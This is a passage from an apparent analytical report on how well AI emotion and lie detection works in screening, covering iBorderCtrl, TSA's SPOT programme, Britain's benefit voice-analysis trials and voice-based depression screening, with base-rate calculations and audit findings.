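| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

Comparing versions of the model on the same photographs, by reading down each column, shows that training on a different collection lowers accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points. The most striking fall, from 92 percent to 49 percent for the model trained on RAF-DB, overstates the loss because RAF-DB is an easier test for every version, including those not trained on it. The review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) attributes losses between collections mainly to differences in labelling,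 in the people shown, in cameras and in how intense the expressions are. An airport differs from a collection of internet photographs in all of these ways.

Security footage is also often blurred or silent. *Face Is Not All You Need* (November 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on clips with damaged or missing signals. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 46.61 out of 100, and the small model GPT-5.4 nano had 26.21. When the face was unclear, removing the sound as well cut one of Gemini's scores from 49.82 to 37.31. Models can evidently use the voice to make up for a poor picture, which they can't do when the footage is silent.

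### Differences between demographic groups

The average false positive rate can be much lower than the rate for some groups. Khan and Stinson ran two face-reading models on photographs that people had labelled by apparent race. Among the faces to which the models gave a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, 23.4 percent of those that appeared white were in fact smiling. The figure was 33 percent for faces that appeared Black, 35.6 percent for East Asian faces and 37.7 percent for Southeast Asian faces. The gap was wider for neutral faces, at 32.7 percent for people who appeared white and 51.2 percent for people who appeared Black.

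These are shares of flagged faces, not false positive rates. If one group's photographs contained more smiles, that group would have more smiling faces among its negative labels even if the models treated everyone alike. To find out whether they do, an auditor would have to count how many of each group's smiling faces the models called negative. The differences are still large enough that anyone buying such a system should ask for that count.

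*CO-VADA* (2025) reported a gap in voice software's sensitivity between male and female speakers. The gap measure was 0.278, where 0 would mean equal treatment, and a method designed to reduce it lowered it only to 0.233. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) found that giving speech models more kinds of input often made them more accurate, but narrowed the gap between men and women in some models and widened it in others. The models also tended to do best in English and worst in Japanese.

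Newer general-purpose models can have much smaller biases. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared how models scored the intensity of men's and women's emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in bias between the sexes was 0.08 for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct and 0.011 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

A screening system flags people who score above a threshold, so even a bias of 0.08 can produce many more false positives. Suppose the scores of calm people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1 percent of calm men. If the software scores women 0.08 too high, it will flag about 6.3 percent of calm women. With a bias of 0.011, it would flag about 1.3 percent.

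### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project whose software was meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. If the software classified a traveller's answers as deceptive, a border guard would question that person further. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reconstructed how the software was designed and tested from the project's published documents.

The developers recruited 32 people, 15 to play honest travellers and 17 to play liars. The liars received false identities, short life stories and a packet of soap powder to pack as if it were drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions, such as what was in their case and where they were born. The software cut the video into one-second segments and turned each into 38 numbers, most of which described things like blinks, head movements and reddening of the face. One recorded the person's gender. The developers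 then trained a neural network on the resulting 86,586 sets of numbers to separate the two roles.

The developers tested the network in nine rounds, each time on one honest person and one liar whom they had left out of the training data. On average, it classified the liars correctly 73.66 percent of the time and the honest people 75.55 percent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 10 to 100 percent for individual liars and from 38 to 100 percent for individual honest people.

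With so few people, the averages are very imprecise. By a standard calculation, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 47 to 100 percent, and the true false positive rate from about 6 to 43 percent. Average accuracy across both roles was about 75 percent, with a range of roughly 61 to 89 percent. The network therefore probably did better than guessing on volunteers like these, but the results are far from enough to establish how often it would flag an honest traveller.

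Accuracy rose to about 95 percent when the developers used material from the same people for both training and testing. Each participant had played a single role, so the network could have scored well by recognising individuals, as could stress software tested on the people it learned from. The drop to 75 percent for new people suggests that this happened. The network had only 30 people to learn from in each round.

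iBorderCtrl's camera may have missed much of what the developers were looking for. The theory behind the system relies on micro-expressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Researchers typically film them at 200 frames per second, but iBorderCtrl used 30, so the shortest would appear in only one or two frames.

Despite these doubts, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik used the published rates to calculate what the system would do at a border. The next table applies a sensitivity of 73.66 percent and a false positive rate of 24.45 percent to 1,000 travellers.

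| | 50 travellers lie | 1 traveller lies |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | about 37 | 0.7 on average |
| Liars missed | about 13 | 0.3 on average |
| Honest travellers flagged | about 232 | about 244 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13.7% | 0.3% |

A flag from this system has a likelihood ratio of about 3, so half the flags would be right only if one traveller in four were lying. In either column, guards would have to question about a quarter of all travellers, although one of the project's aims was to make crossings faster.

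Even this calculation is generous to the system, because it treats the published rates as if they applied to whole travellers. The rates must apply to parts of an interview, since each round included only one liar and one honest person, and a single verdict on one person cannot be 57 percent right. If the 24.45 percent applied to each answer independently and a flag on any of the 13 answers were enough, about 97 percent of honest travellers would be flagged. A sensible operator would combine the answers better, but the test did not establish how well any such combination works on new people.

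### Lie detectors in 2026

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of software that looks for lies in people's words. Across the 3,653 models it pooled, accuracy averaged 74.4 percent when half the statements were lies. A system with that accuracy on both lies and true statements would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, close to that of iBorderCtrl.

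Only 12.46 percent of the research reports used lies that anyone could verify, such as false descriptions of an object that the researchers could also see. In about a quarter, researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as a court's decision or an observer's impression. A quarter of the reports used the same collection of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. Software could score well on this collection by learning differences in how the two groups write that are unrelated to lying.

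Loconte and colleagues describe 70 to 75 percent accuracy as an apparent ceiling, partly because methods in which people analyse statements by hand reach about the same level. Newer techniques have barely raised it. Compared with simple statistical models, language models trained further on examples of lies did 3.5 percentage points better, and large language models prompted without that training did 1.2 points worse. The review's literature search ended in March 2025, so it does not cover models released since then.

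Systems that use video and sound as well as words can score higher. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was 87.82 percent accurate on clips from real trials. In other tests, which used laboratory recordings and a game show, the researchers trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third, and its accuracy averaged 60.11 percent.

The drop from 88 to 60 percent overstates the system's fragility, because the second test left out the trial clips. On the three datasets in that test, the system averaged about 66 percent when it had trained on material of the same kind, so unfamiliar material lowered its accuracy by about six points. The trial clips seem to be unusually easy to classify, or unusually easy to exploit. There are only 121 of them, showing 56 people. Their labels come from the outcomes of the trials, with a guilty verdict counting as evidence of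 lying (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025, *Hidden in Plain Sight*). Jurors may have watched the same testimony before reaching their verdict, so a system could do well by learning what makes a witness unconvincing, even if some unconvincing witnesses were telling the truth.

Huang and colleagues also built a dataset from a television show in which two of every three contestants pretend to have someone else's job. Their system averaged 62.58 percent accuracy when trained and tested on contestants from the same country, and 57.69 percent when tested on contestants from a different one. Calling every contestant a liar would have been right 66.7 percent of the time. The system may still have picked up some real signs of lying, since it did not give the same answer every time, but its accuracy on this show is no evidence that it would be useful.

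### Whether stronger AI would solve the problem

AI is improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date. They also don't show the limit of what AI can do, because many of the models tested were small or old. Miah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, for example, and the models in Hallmen's study were small enough for the researchers to run themselves.

Better models and better testing can remove some errors. Hallmen and colleagues showed that poor questions had made good models score badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with experts no better than chance when it was told to give exactly 25 emotions for every face, but its agreement was 0.432 under different instructions. Better tracking may help too. In tests by Miah and colleagues, two general-purpose video models did little better than guessing on the trial clips when they had only the pictures, while an older type of network that examined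 more frames per second reached 82 percent. A stronger model could also make more use of context, such as what someone is saying and what has just happened to them. More training data from more countries should reduce the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar material and the gaps between groups.

But more frames did not help on every set of videos. On another set, in which volunteers lied on instruction about people they liked or disliked, the same network was only 54 percent accurate from the pictures. The faces in those videos may not have shown much about who was lying.

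A better model cannot make up for information that is missing from a recording. Suppose 6 percent of liars and 2 percent of honest travellers hesitate and look away in exactly the same way. Liars are then three times as likely as honest travellers to behave like this, so the behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 3. Software that analyses only the recording cannot raise that ratio, however capable it is, just as a perfect scowl detector could not tell which scowlers were angry. A model could do better only by finding another difference between the two groups in the recording or by using other information, such as a travel record that contradicts the traveller's story. In the second case, it would be checking facts and would hardly need to analyse the face.

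Mistakes that most labellers share also limit a model's accuracy. A model trained on many thousands of labels can average out random mistakes and become more accurate than any one labeller, but it can't average out shared ones. If observers generally mistake concentration for anger, a model that learns perfectly from them will do the same, and a test scored with their labels will count its mistakes as correct answers. Agreement with experts, where AI has already caught up, is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in screening.

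If one traveller in 1,000 is lying, a system with iBorderCtrl's sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about 0.07 percent for half its flags to be right. That is some 330 times lower than the rate iBorderCtrl's developers measured. Raising average accuracy from 75 percent to 85 or even 95 percent would not be enough.

A convincing test could still show that the limit had changed. Loconte and colleagues suggest that developers publish their plan in advance, freeze the trained model and then test it on newly collected data. For a border system, that data should come from new travellers who have their own reasons to lie and speak a range of languages. Customs officers could check whether travellers had lied about their luggage by searching a random sample, including people the system had not flagged. To show a false positive rate below 0.07 percent, the system would have to screen more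 than 4,000 honest travellers and flag none of them, and do the same with as many again for each group whose rate the operator wanted to guarantee.

For emotion readers, the equivalent would be close agreement with what people say they feel at the time, in ordinary situations and on subjects that matter little to them. The best current scores on that test are close to zero. Neither approach would work for hostile intent, since a search cannot rule it out and an attacker would not report it.

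## Trials and audits of systems in use

One of the most closely audited programmes for screening travellers for hostile intent used human observers rather than AI. In Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. They had to infer emotion from behaviour and intent from emotion, as software would, so their results give some idea of the problems an automated system would face.

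### How SPOT worked

TSA began testing SPOT in 2003 and introduced it at 42 airports in the 2007 fiscal year. *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, describes a three-stage process.

In the first stage, two officers scanned the queue and chatted briefly with passengers. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess someone. The procedures listed 94 signs, each worth points. The signs included whistling, bad body odour and "excessive grooming", according to The Intercept, which published the list.

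Passengers who scored above a threshold, and anyone travelling with them, went on to the second stage. Officers patted them down, searched their bags, checked their documents and made casual conversation while looking for more signs. This took 13 minutes on average. If a passenger's score passed a second, higher threshold, or the search turned up something like a false passport, the officers called the police. In the third stage, the police could question the passenger, run a criminal records check, and release or arrest them.

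By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports. The programme cost around $200 million a year and had cost about $900 million since 2007, mostly in pay.

### What the flags led to

GAO published counts for two periods, the first in a 2010 audit and the second in the 2013 one.

| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers sent to be searched and questioned | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
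| Passed to the police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of those searched | 0.7% | 0.6% |

TSA's records were too unreliable for GAO to report what the 365 arrests were for. For the earlier period, GAO found that police had arrested 427 people for being in the country illegally, 209 on outstanding warrants, 166 for carrying fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. Most of the others fell into a catch-all category that included drunkenness, theft and domestic violence. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of the cases. They did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist, and they might not have found out if it had. TSA told GAO in 2013 that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for terrorist ties, but those agencies rarely, if ever, reported back.

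The Intercept obtained a more detailed record from one large airport, covering five weeks in 2007. Officers there picked out 429 passengers and passed 47 to the police. The police arrested 16 of them, including 14 over their immigration status. In several cases, officers noted that the passenger admitted being nervous about that status. One woman was flying home because she could not find work. The officers had correctly detected fear in these passengers, but the fear had nothing to do with attacking an aircraft.

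SPOT had a very low false positive rate. About 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports in the earlier period, so officers flagged roughly one boarding in 13,000, or 0.008 percent. A rate that low would make half the flags correct in the earlier million-person example, where the system caught 90 percent of the dangerous people. The rate must have been higher among the passengers officers watched, since they could not watch everyone. Any screener can achieve a low false positive rate by flagging hardly anybody, so the program's value depended on how many dangerous passengers the officers caught, which TSA had no way to measure.

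As a partial check, GAO traced the travel of people whom prosecutors later linked to six terrorist plots and found that at least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, a total of at least 23 times. One flew from Minneapolis in December 2007 to join fighters in Somalia, and another left Newark in August 2008 for training in Pakistan. GAO suggested studying airport video to see whether these people had shown any of the signs. They may not have shown any, since someone flying to a training camp has no attack to carry out that day and may feel calm.

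Even if all 23 trips fell within the period of the first count and officers had flagged every one, there would have been about 6,600 flags for each correct one. Many people would accept that ratio if each flag led only to a bag search and a correct flag stopped an attack. TSA made a similar argument in 2012. Its calculation of SPOT's return on investment assumed one attack on the scale of September 11 every year, at a cost of $50 billion. At that rate, a $200 million programme pays for itself if it prevents one attack in 250. If such an attack comes once in 50 years, SPOT has to prevent one in five. GAO found that TSA had not adequately supported its assumption about how often attacks occur, and TSA's evidence that the officers were effective came largely from a study with serious flaws.

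### The government's validation study

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, published that study in 2011. At 43 airports, officers searched and questioned 23,265 passengers chosen by their behaviour and 71,589 chosen at random. The researchers counted a passenger as "high-risk" if the officers found fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. By these measures SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, and a DHS official told Congress it was nine times as likely.

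Comparing flagged passengers with randomly chosen ones was the right idea, and few screening programmes have attempted it on this scale. But passengers flagged for their behaviour started the second stage with enough points to pass the first threshold, while those chosen at random usually started at or near zero. Both groups had to reach the same total before officers called the police. If the two thresholds were 4 and 6 points, for example, a flagged passenger would need at most two more points, while a randomly chosen passenger starting at zero would need six.

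Police can arrest only the people they meet, so the flagged group was bound to produce more arrests. The reasons for arrest support this explanation. Every randomly chosen passenger whom police arrested had fraudulent documents or an illegal item. Most arrests in the flagged group were for other things, such as outstanding warrants or public drunkenness, some of which police discover only when they check a person's record. When the researchers left arrests out, SPOT was only slightly better than random selection at finding fraudulent documents and illegal items.

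GAO found several other problems:

- The same officers selected and searched the passengers, so they knew who was in which group. They may have searched the random passengers less carefully.
- The airports volunteered, and their managers decided when and where to collect data.
- Officers collected 61 percent of the data on random passengers between July and September 2010, but only 33 percent of the data on flagged ones. Summer travellers may differ from those at other times of year.
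- Some officers ignored the procedure for random selection. At one airport they called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.

GAO concluded that the study did not show whether SPOT worked. The officers may well have been somewhat better than chance at finding smugglers and people with false papers. But if one passenger in a million were an attacker, only about one in 111,000 flagged passengers would be, even if the ninefold figure were right and also held for attackers.

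The study also used 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010 to examine which signs were informative, and found that 14 of 41 were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO repeated the analysis with all the data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were less common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure. Those 20 results may partly reflect how passengers got into the data. Everyone in it had already scored enough points for a referral, so a passenger who was not fidgeting must usually have shown some other sign. If the other signs were better evidence, fidgeting would be less common among the high-risk passengers in the data, even if it was weak evidence of high risk among passengers in general. GAO also considered the records too unreliable for this kind of analysis because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger.

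### The dispute with the department, and what remains of SPOT

GAO recommended in 2013 that TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence that the behavioural signs worked. GAO cited reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people judging from behaviour whether someone was lying were right about 54 percent of the time. If that rate applies equally to liars and truth-tellers, a judgement that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

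DHS rejected the recommendation. It accused GAO of making statistical errors and of overlooking supportive research that DHS could not publish for security reasons. It also objected that most experiments on lying have little relevance to airports. That objection is fair for studies of student volunteers, but some of the studies involved high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. DHS also cited the RAND review of behavioural signs mentioned earlier. GAO replied that RAND had considered a much wider range of evidence, including phone tracking and online activity, which SPOT officers did not have.

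DHS also argued that SPOT was only meant to notice simple emotions such as fear and send passengers who showed them for closer screening. That is a more modest aim, and a search is milder than detention. However, TSA wrote in its strategic plan that behaviour detection must be dedicated to finding people who intend to do harm or have links to terrorist networks.

TSA then shortened its list to 36 signs and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only 3 of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Most of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. In another audit, GAO found that TSA had data on how well its checkpoint screening and explosives dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

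Officers accused colleagues of choosing passengers by race. TSA investigated Newark airport, concluded that one manager had directed some profiling there, and fired him. An investigation in Honolulu found no evidence of profiling. In Boston, the DHS inspector general found evidence of "appearance profiling" but no sign that officers had profiled passengers by race to meet quotas. GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers at four airports, and five believed that profiling was happening where they worked.

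In a small study of a similar programme in another country, passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others of similar physical appearance. The researchers attributed the original result more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

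Nobody can say how common profiling was in SPOT as a whole, because its database had no field for race. TSA later collected demographic data on about 1,200 referrals at 11 airports but stopped in 2017 without analysing the data, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019).

TSA cut the number of behaviour officers from about 3,100 to 2,600 after the 2013 audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, and ended the stand-alone programme in 2017. It still uses the method on a smaller scale. By January 2019 it had trained 2,541 of its roughly 43,000 screeners in a revised version, which they use mostly alongside explosives dogs. A dog can provide the independent second check that SPOT lacked, because it responds to explosives whether or not the person carrying them is nervous. GAO found that supervisors' checklists still did not include looking for profiling, and DHS agreed to correct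 this.

### Voice analysis of benefit claimants

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested Voice Risk Analysis, software meant to detect lies over the telephone. It came from Nemesysco, the Israeli company whose voice software did no better than chance in the Oklahoma jail study. The London borough of Harrow began using it in May 2007 to review claims for help with rent and council tax. Six more councils joined later that year, and another 18 took part in a larger trial from late 2008. DWP had called the early results positive and offered a further £1.5 million, according to ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud*.

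In the calls described in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010), an operator first asked for uncontroversial facts, such as name and address, to record the claimant's normal voice. The operator then followed a script about income, savings and household. If the software detected signs of stress, the operator saw a message flash on the screen and heard a beep, but could not depart from the script to challenge the answer. Afterwards the operator considered the beeps and the claimant's manner, and decided whether to fast-track the claim, ask for documents, call again or arrange an interview.

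The councils usually left out complicated claims, and claimants who were elderly or had indicated a learning disability or mental health problem. This was considerate, but it means the results provide little evidence of how the software would treat those people if it screened everyone.

DWP dropped the lie detector technology in 2010. Only five of 23 trials succeeded, according to a news report reposted by the blog Exile on Moan Street (2010). *Lie detectors abandoned*, a post on an advice workers' forum that quotes The Register, gives the cost as £2.16 million and quotes DWP's conclusion that the evidence was "not compelling enough" to recommend the system. Some councils carried on with it. In 2014, 24 of the 200 councils that replied to a campaign group had used the software or were considering it, according to Left Foot Forward's *Three things you should know about benefit fraud lie detector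 tests* (2014).

Harrow's early figures help explain why councils found the software attractive. It rated 119 claimants as high risk, 12 percent of those assessed, and investigators found that the council was paying 43 of them incorrectly. The council put its savings at £336,711, according to TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*. On these figures, 36 percent of the flags were correct, a far higher share than any airport system could achieve.

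That does not show that the software worked, because the result also depends on how many of the other claimants (about 873, calculated from the percentages) were receiving incorrect payments. The next table shows three possibilities.

| Share of unflagged claims that were wrong | Wrong claims missed | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 83% | 8% | 10 |
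| 10% | 87 | 33% | 9% | 3.8 |
| 36% | 315 | 12% | 12% | 1 |

The software is a good detector in the first row and worthless in the last, where the council would have found about 43 errors even by choosing 119 claimants at random. The number of errors found and the money saved are the same in all three rows. Harrow could have found out which row was correct by investigating a random 100 of the claimants it had cleared. It would have expected to find about 1 error if the first row was correct, 10 if the second was, and 36 if the third was.

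An incorrect payment is also poor ground truth for whether a claimant lied. The claimant may have misunderstood a question or forgotten to report a pay rise. Such a person could answer calmly and sincerely, so the software might correctly detect no lying in their voice and still clear an incorrect claim.

Even if the calls uncovered more errors, the software may not be the reason. Staff told Adams and colleagues that speaking to claimants by telephone and using the script did most to bring out important information. They considered the beeps unreliable, because background noise set some off and others seemed to come at random. To find out what the software added, a council would have to run the same calls with the beeps turned off for a random half of claimants. A third group, whose operators heard random beeps, would show whether meaningless beeps work just as well by making operators listen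 harder.

The harm to honest claimants is unknown. Adams and colleagues could not include the views of people whom the software had wrongly flagged, or who had dropped their claims after the call, because they found too few of them. Nearly all the claimants they interviewed had been rated low risk, and most had not realised that software was analysing their voices. Several said they would have been anxious if they had known, and a stress detector is likely to flag an anxious caller who is honest.

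### Kiosks and cameras

There is much less evidence from real use for newer AI systems. AVATAR, the border kiosk from the University of Arizona, has an animated interviewer that asks travellers questions while sensors record their eyes, voice and movements. Its developers have tested it mainly on volunteers playing a part, which leaves the same doubts as the iBorderCtrl experiment. In 2013, GAO found automated methods more promising than unaided observation but still at an early stage. A kiosk would be easier to audit than SPOT's officers because it can put the same questions to everyone and record every answer.

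In a trial, Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, sent images from cameras at station ticket barriers to Amazon software that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions. Documents obtained by Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, suggest that the aim was to measure satisfaction and perhaps sell advertising. The trial was therefore measuring crowds, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often software would flag an innocent passenger.

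The weakest evidence comes from manufacturers, who supplied their own accuracy figures at the Beijing police exhibition that Zhang reported on in June 2026. Police who buy such equipment still need to know how many ordinary people it flags per day at a busy station, and what happened when officers followed up the flags.

### Why drowsiness alarms are different

Since July 2024 the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. Carmakers do not have to use a camera, and many systems infer drowsiness from how the driver steers. The car must warn the driver by level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. At level 8, a person is sleepy and has to make some effort to stay awake.

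Drowsiness in drivers is much easier to study than hostile intent. Researchers can keep volunteers awake overnight, put them in a simulator and ask every few minutes how sleepy they feel. The volunteers have little reason to lie, and drifting out of the lane is a second, independent sign of drowsiness. Drowsiness is also far more common among drivers than terrorism is among passengers.

A needless beep takes up about a second of a driver's time, whereas a SPOT referral took 13 minutes and included the indignity of a public pat-down. The roughly 61,000 referrals in 2011 and 2012 took up more than 13,000 hours of passengers' time.

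A driver who gets a drowsiness warning can also check it immediately. A wide-awake driver knows the warning is wrong and can ignore it, while a sleepy one may recognise the feeling and stop for coffee. Drivers do misjudge how tired they are, but they have information that the car does not. A guard who receives a flag for hostile intent cannot check it this way, and a passenger's denial does not establish that the flag is wrong.

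A false warning is harmless when only the driver hears it, but it becomes a serious accusation when it goes to a haulage firm that disciplines drivers for repeated warnings, even though the detector's error rate is the same. Drivers would then have good reason to cover the camera or avoid whatever triggers the detector.

### How people treat the flags they review

Agencies often respond to worries about false positives by promising that a person will review each flag. In the British trials, the reviewers largely discounted the alarm. Operators who had heard background noise set it off treated its beeps at most as a prompt to listen more closely. Their scepticism probably protected some honest claimants, but it also meant the councils were paying for software whose main output their staff did not trust.

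Under SPOT, a passenger's chance of being searched probably depended partly on who was on duty. Over two years, individual officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers took part in no referrals. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined. Some airports may have had more passengers who behaved suspiciously, but 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that people could interpret some signs differently.

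An agency that measures its reviewers by how many flags they confirm also gives them a reason to confirm false ones. At Newark, investigators found no formal quota, but officers widely believed that making more referrals led to promotion, and most worried that their managers cared only about the numbers. TSA later warned managers that collecting individual referral rates could lead officers to refer more people.

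One remedy is to hide the machine's conclusion from reviewers. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, an account by the legal campaign group Foxglove, reports that DWP does this with an algorithm that scores benefit claims for risk. Caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and do not see the scores. The mix matters as much as hiding the scores, because caseworkers who received only high-risk cases could infer how the algorithm had scored them.

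Blind review is harder at an airport, where the officer sees the passenger in person, but it is possible. A computer could send some randomly chosen passengers to the same desk as the flagged ones without telling the officer why anyone was sent. Members of the expert panel that DHS convened to assess its SPOT study suggested something similar, with one group of officers choosing the passengers and another searching them. This test would inconvenience some passengers the system had not flagged, but airports already search some passengers at random and might be able to use those searches.

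### Designing a field trial

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has shown that a large agency can test a screening system against random selection. One of its machine-learning models flags possible fraud in claims for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP also found that the model sent too many older claimants and foreign nationals for review. The model does not infer emotions, but an agency could use the same method to test a system that does.

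A trial at a customs post could start by running the software without anyone acting on its flags in the usual way. Suppose it scores 100,000 travellers and flags 1,000. Officers then search all 1,000 and a random 5,000 of the 99,000 unflagged travellers, without knowing which ones were flagged. They find contraband on 50 of the flagged travellers and 10 of the unflagged travellers they searched.

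| | Travellers | Searched | Smugglers found | Estimated smugglers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 198 |

Each unflagged traveller whom officers searched stands for about 20 in the whole group, so the 10 smugglers found in those searches imply about 198 among all unflagged travellers. The software flagged around 50 of 248 smugglers, a sensitivity of 20 percent, and its false positive rate was just under 1 percent. The flag was still useful, because flagged travellers were about 20 times as likely to be smuggling as the average traveller. If officers had searched only flagged travellers, they could not have estimated how many smugglers the software missed.

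Ten discoveries in 5,000 searches are compatible with about 95 to 364 missed smugglers, so the true sensitivity could be between 12 and 34 percent. A larger random sample would narrow this range. The agency should set the sample size before the trial starts, because adding airports halfway through helped spoil the SPOT comparison.

The agency should also decide in advance what counts as success. SPOT's evaluators grouped passengers with false documents, drugs or arrests together as high-risk, although TSA had set up the programme to find people planning attacks. Contraband is good ground truth for a customs post that wants to find smugglers. The results should include separate false positive rates for groups such as nervous flyers, people with disabilities and speakers of different languages.

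Outside experts need access to the data as well. DHS gave its panel of 12 one day of meetings to assess the SPOT study and withheld the list of signs, the data and the full final report. Several members complained that this hampered their work, yet DHS later cited the panel's support when it argued with GAO.

Finally, someone has to follow up with the people who were wrongly flagged, including those who missed a flight or gave up a valid claim. Otherwise the agency cannot estimate how much harm false positives cause.

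A trial like this could work for smuggling, benefit errors or drowsiness, but planned attacks are too rare. The SPOT study searched 71,589 randomly chosen passengers. If one passenger in a million were an attacker, a sample that size would have about a 7 percent chance of containing one. An agency could send in actors with fake bombs, but they would have no hostile intent and little to fear if caught. The agency could still measure how many ordinary passengers the system flags and how much that burdens them, but not how many attackers it would catch.

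## Screening for depression and suicide risk

The case for screening is strongest in mental health care. A flag is meant to get someone help, and the first response can be as mild as a nurse asking how the patient has been sleeping. Clinicians can also check a flag with a diagnostic interview and offer accepted treatments.

Depression is far more common than hostile intent. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, put the US prevalence of major depressive episodes at 8.6 percent. Death by suicide within a year is about 700 times rarer. According to SMI Adviser, an information service for clinicians, more than 40,000 Americans die by suicide each year, which is about 1 person in 8,000.

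If a screening test for depression had 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, about 63 percent of the people it flagged would have depression. If a test predicted suicide within a year with the same sensitivity and specificity, about one in 450 of the people it flagged would die by suicide in that year.

### Detecting depression from half a minute of speech

Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer. Mazur and colleagues tested software that analyses these patterns in the sound of a voice and ignores the words. It came from Kintsugi, a Californian start-up that employed three of the five authors.

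The researchers recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. They also filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about depression symptoms, scored from 0 to 27. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more as depression. Kintsugi trained the software on 10,442 of the participants and tested it on the other 4,456.

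The software did not classify 920 people in the test, about one in five, and recommended further evaluation for them. Among the rest, its sensitivity was 71.3 percent and its specificity was 73.5 percent, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If depressed people were as likely as others to go unclassified, the software detected only about 57 percent of all the depressed people in the test.

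In the study, 69 percent of flags were correct, but just over 45 percent of the volunteers were depressed by this measure. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people who all get a verdict. The depression rate for a clinic is an assumption, and the rate for the world comes from a World Health Organization estimate of 280 million people with depression, cited in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026).

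| Population | Share depressed | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's volunteers | 45% | 3,209 | 1,458 | 69% |
| Patients at a clinic | 15% | 1,070 | 2,253 | 32% |
| US population | 8.6% | 613 | 2,422 | 20% |
| World population | 3.5% | 250 | 2,557 | 9% |

A rate of one correct flag in three or five is far higher than any system for finding terrorists could achieve. It may be high enough to justify a few questions from a doctor, but it is too low to justify starting treatment.

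Error rates also differed between men and women. The software wrongly flagged 31 percent of women without depression and 16 percent of men without it. It missed 41 percent of depressed men and 26 percent of depressed women. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the software may have learned to associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression, because women made up 69.5 percent of the training group and depression is more common among women.

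### Why the questionnaire is hard to beat

The PHQ-9 is itself a screening test. Mazur and colleagues give its sensitivity and specificity for depression as 88 percent each, so software that predicts PHQ-9 scores will reproduce some of the test's errors. If the software's flags depend only on which side of the cut-off a person's PHQ-9 score falls, it would flag about 66 percent of people with depression and 32 percent of people without it, which lowers its likelihood ratio from 2.7 to about 2.1. At a base rate of 8.6 percent, about 16 percent of the voice software's flags would be correct, compared with 41 percent of the questionnaire's.

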